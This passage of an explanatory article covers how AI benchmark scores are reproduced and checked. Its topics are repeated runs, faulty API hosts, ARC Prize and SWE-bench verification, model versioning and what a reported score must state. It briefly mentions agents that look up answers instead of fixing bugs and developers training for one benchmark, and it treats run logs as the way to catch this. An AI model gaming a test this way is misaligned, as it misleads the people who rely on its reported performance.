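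More repeats narrow the intervals. In the long-text test, Artificial Analysis went from 10 repeats to 25, and the average interval shrank from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The extra repeats alone should have narrowed it to about ±3.0 (4.7 × √(10/25)). The rest of the improvement probably came from a better grading model and from correcting the answer keys for two of the test's 25 questions.

Repeating 25 questions 25 times is a good way to compare two copies of one model, because both get the same questions. It is a much weaker test of how well the model recalls long texts in general, since there are still only 25 questions.

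The poor results mostly had mundane causes. Some hosts cap the length of an answer, which cuts off a reasoning model before it finishes. One GLM-5.3 endpoint with a cap of 16,384 tokens got 7.6% on the science questions, against 63.6% for the reference. An endpoint with that science score would still get an index of about 71 if it matched the reference on the other two tests, because science counts for only a third of the index. Other hosts returned tool instructions in the wrong format, such as a booking ID as a number where the tool expected text.

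Aggressive rounding of the weights did little harm here, though MLPerf's quality targets and accuracy gates guard against such damage. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model, with 4-bit weights were in line with an 8-bit reference.

These findings also affect other testers. If the developer of an open model sells no API, ARC Prize tests the model through another public provider. A tester who chose the wrong host for GLM-5.3 could have published a science score about an eighth of the correct one and attributed the low score to the model.

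### Asking for the code and the logs

Testers can't run every system themselves, so some ask entrants for enough material to check a score afterwards. ARC Prize has a separate leaderboard for systems that outsiders build. *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard* calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design" and doesn't display them. Entrants must publish the code that produced the result, because a file of answers doesn't show how the entrant got them.

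ARC Prize may verify an entry that looks exceptional. The entrant packages everything as a notebook that runs with one click on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. ARC Prize reads the code to check that it doesn't log the tasks or send them to an unknown service, swaps in the hidden tasks and runs the notebook, all within 12 hours. It reimburses up to $2,500 of the cost of a verified high score.

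Its yearly competition is stricter still, since the winning programs can run offline, so no outside company sees the tasks. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks this year, and Faisal gives the best score as 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Scores from offline runs are probably the most trustworthy kind, but the best-known models can't be tested this way because their developers won't share the weights.

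The leaderboard for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, has asked entrants for a package closer to MLPerf's, with the code changes the model wrote, the test logs and a step-by-step record of each attempt. A reader can use the record to see whether an agent fixed the bug or looked up the answer. But like MLPerf's logs, the record covers only the runs that the entrant submitted.

### MLCommons moves towards models

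MLCommons has begun to apply its own approach to model behavior with a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers and has other models judge the replies. The grade depends partly on how often the chatbot gives an unsafe reply compared with reference systems. As with the Endpoint Accuracy Index, this comparison makes a result easier to interpret, because few people know whether 1% unsafe replies is good or bad.

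MLCommons also has an MLPerf Agent working group. Because an agent is a model plus a harness, the group will face a harder form of ARC Prize's problem. If it fixes the harness, as the closed division would suggest, it may time systems that nobody uses, but if it lets each company bring its own, the results will be hard to compare. It could use the closed division for a fixed harness and the open division for companies' own, provided companies state in their advertisements which division a number came from.

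### Why outside testing remains hard

A tester who uses an API doesn't control which model it serves. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The version that customers could buy scored 53% at medium effort, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The preview was tested independently and its score was presumably right, but that version never went on sale.

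Developers also update models that are already on sale. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash appears twice in ARC Prize's results, with 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September and 78.1% for the 17 October version. Without dates, a tester who got 78% could not tell whether the 72.9% score was wrong or the model had changed. Artificial Analysis dates each endpoint's result for this reason.

Repeated runs would settle many arguments, but they are expensive. The twelve runs in the GPT-6 Astra table cost about $358,500 at retail prices, and ten repeats of each would cost about $3.6 million. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once and spend no more than $10,000 per run. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that cap, the cheapest by 73%.

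With one run per setting, odd results stay unexplained. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning. Low reasoning might lower scores in these games, or one of the runs might have gone unusually well or badly. A second run of each would cost about $88,000.

Independent checks need funding, and AI developers have the most money. ARC Prize takes donations and free API credits from them. It discloses the donors, gives them no say over methods or timing, and bars staff with a stake in a company from decisions about that company's results. A panel of three academics reviews the policy, but not individual results. These rules are sensible, but ARC Prize still needs the developers' cooperation to test a model before launch. Epoch has been in a more awkward position, because OpenAI paid for the core problems of FrontierMath.

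ARC Prize also chooses which models to test, and normally tests a commercial API only if it brings in more than $10 million a month. It reasons that companies with many customers are under pressure to make models that work well on a wide range of tasks, so they are less likely to train for one benchmark. The rule saves money and limits how many companies see the hidden tasks, but a small developer with an excellent model may be limited to the Community Leaderboard.

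Keeping benchmark questions secret also makes their faults harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in public benchmarks because they could read the questions. If a hidden task has a wrong answer key, only the organisers can notice, and every model loses the same point without anyone knowing why. A reasonable compromise is to publish a set of similar tasks, retire the hidden ones after a year or so, and then release them for inspection.

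### What a reported score must include

The table below lists what another team needs to know to repeat a model test. The right-hand column gives these details for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, one of the better-documented scores of the year.

| What to state | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Exact model, version and test date, and whether customers can get it | GPT-6 Astra, results published on its launch day in September 2026 |
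| Benchmark version, part used and number of items | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set (55 games in an earlier ARC Prize test) |
| Harness, with the exact version of its code | Provider adapter, from a public repository |
| Prompts, reasoning effort and token limits | High effort; the rest is in the configuration file |
| Memory and tools | Keeps private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories; no code or web tools |
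| Scoring rule | Number of actions, compared with the median person who finished the level |
| Number of runs, and how the tester chose the one reported | One run at each of six effort levels; this is the best |
| Uncertainty | Unknown, because no level had a second run |
| Cost | $18,817 at retail prices |
| Logs, and how the tester treated cheating | Replays of the games |
| Whether the model could have seen the items | Hidden, but sent through an API under a no-retention agreement |
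| Who ran the test, and who funds them | ARC Prize, which takes donations from AI companies |

The other five effort levels scored between 96.7% and 98.6%, so the 99.9% score may be partly a result of picking the best of six. A fairer summary would be "about 98% at every effort level". According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, and the published page gave 99.99%.

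Even with every row filled in, another team couldn't repeat this exact test, because it doesn't have the semi-private games, but it could run the same code on the 25 public ones. Testers who keep their main test hidden should therefore publish a public-set score from the same settings, which outsiders can try to reproduce.

If the second team's score is far from the first team's, the second team should check the harness first, then the effort level and the model's date. For example, OpenAI recovered 25 missing points on the public games by reading the transcripts and changing two settings.
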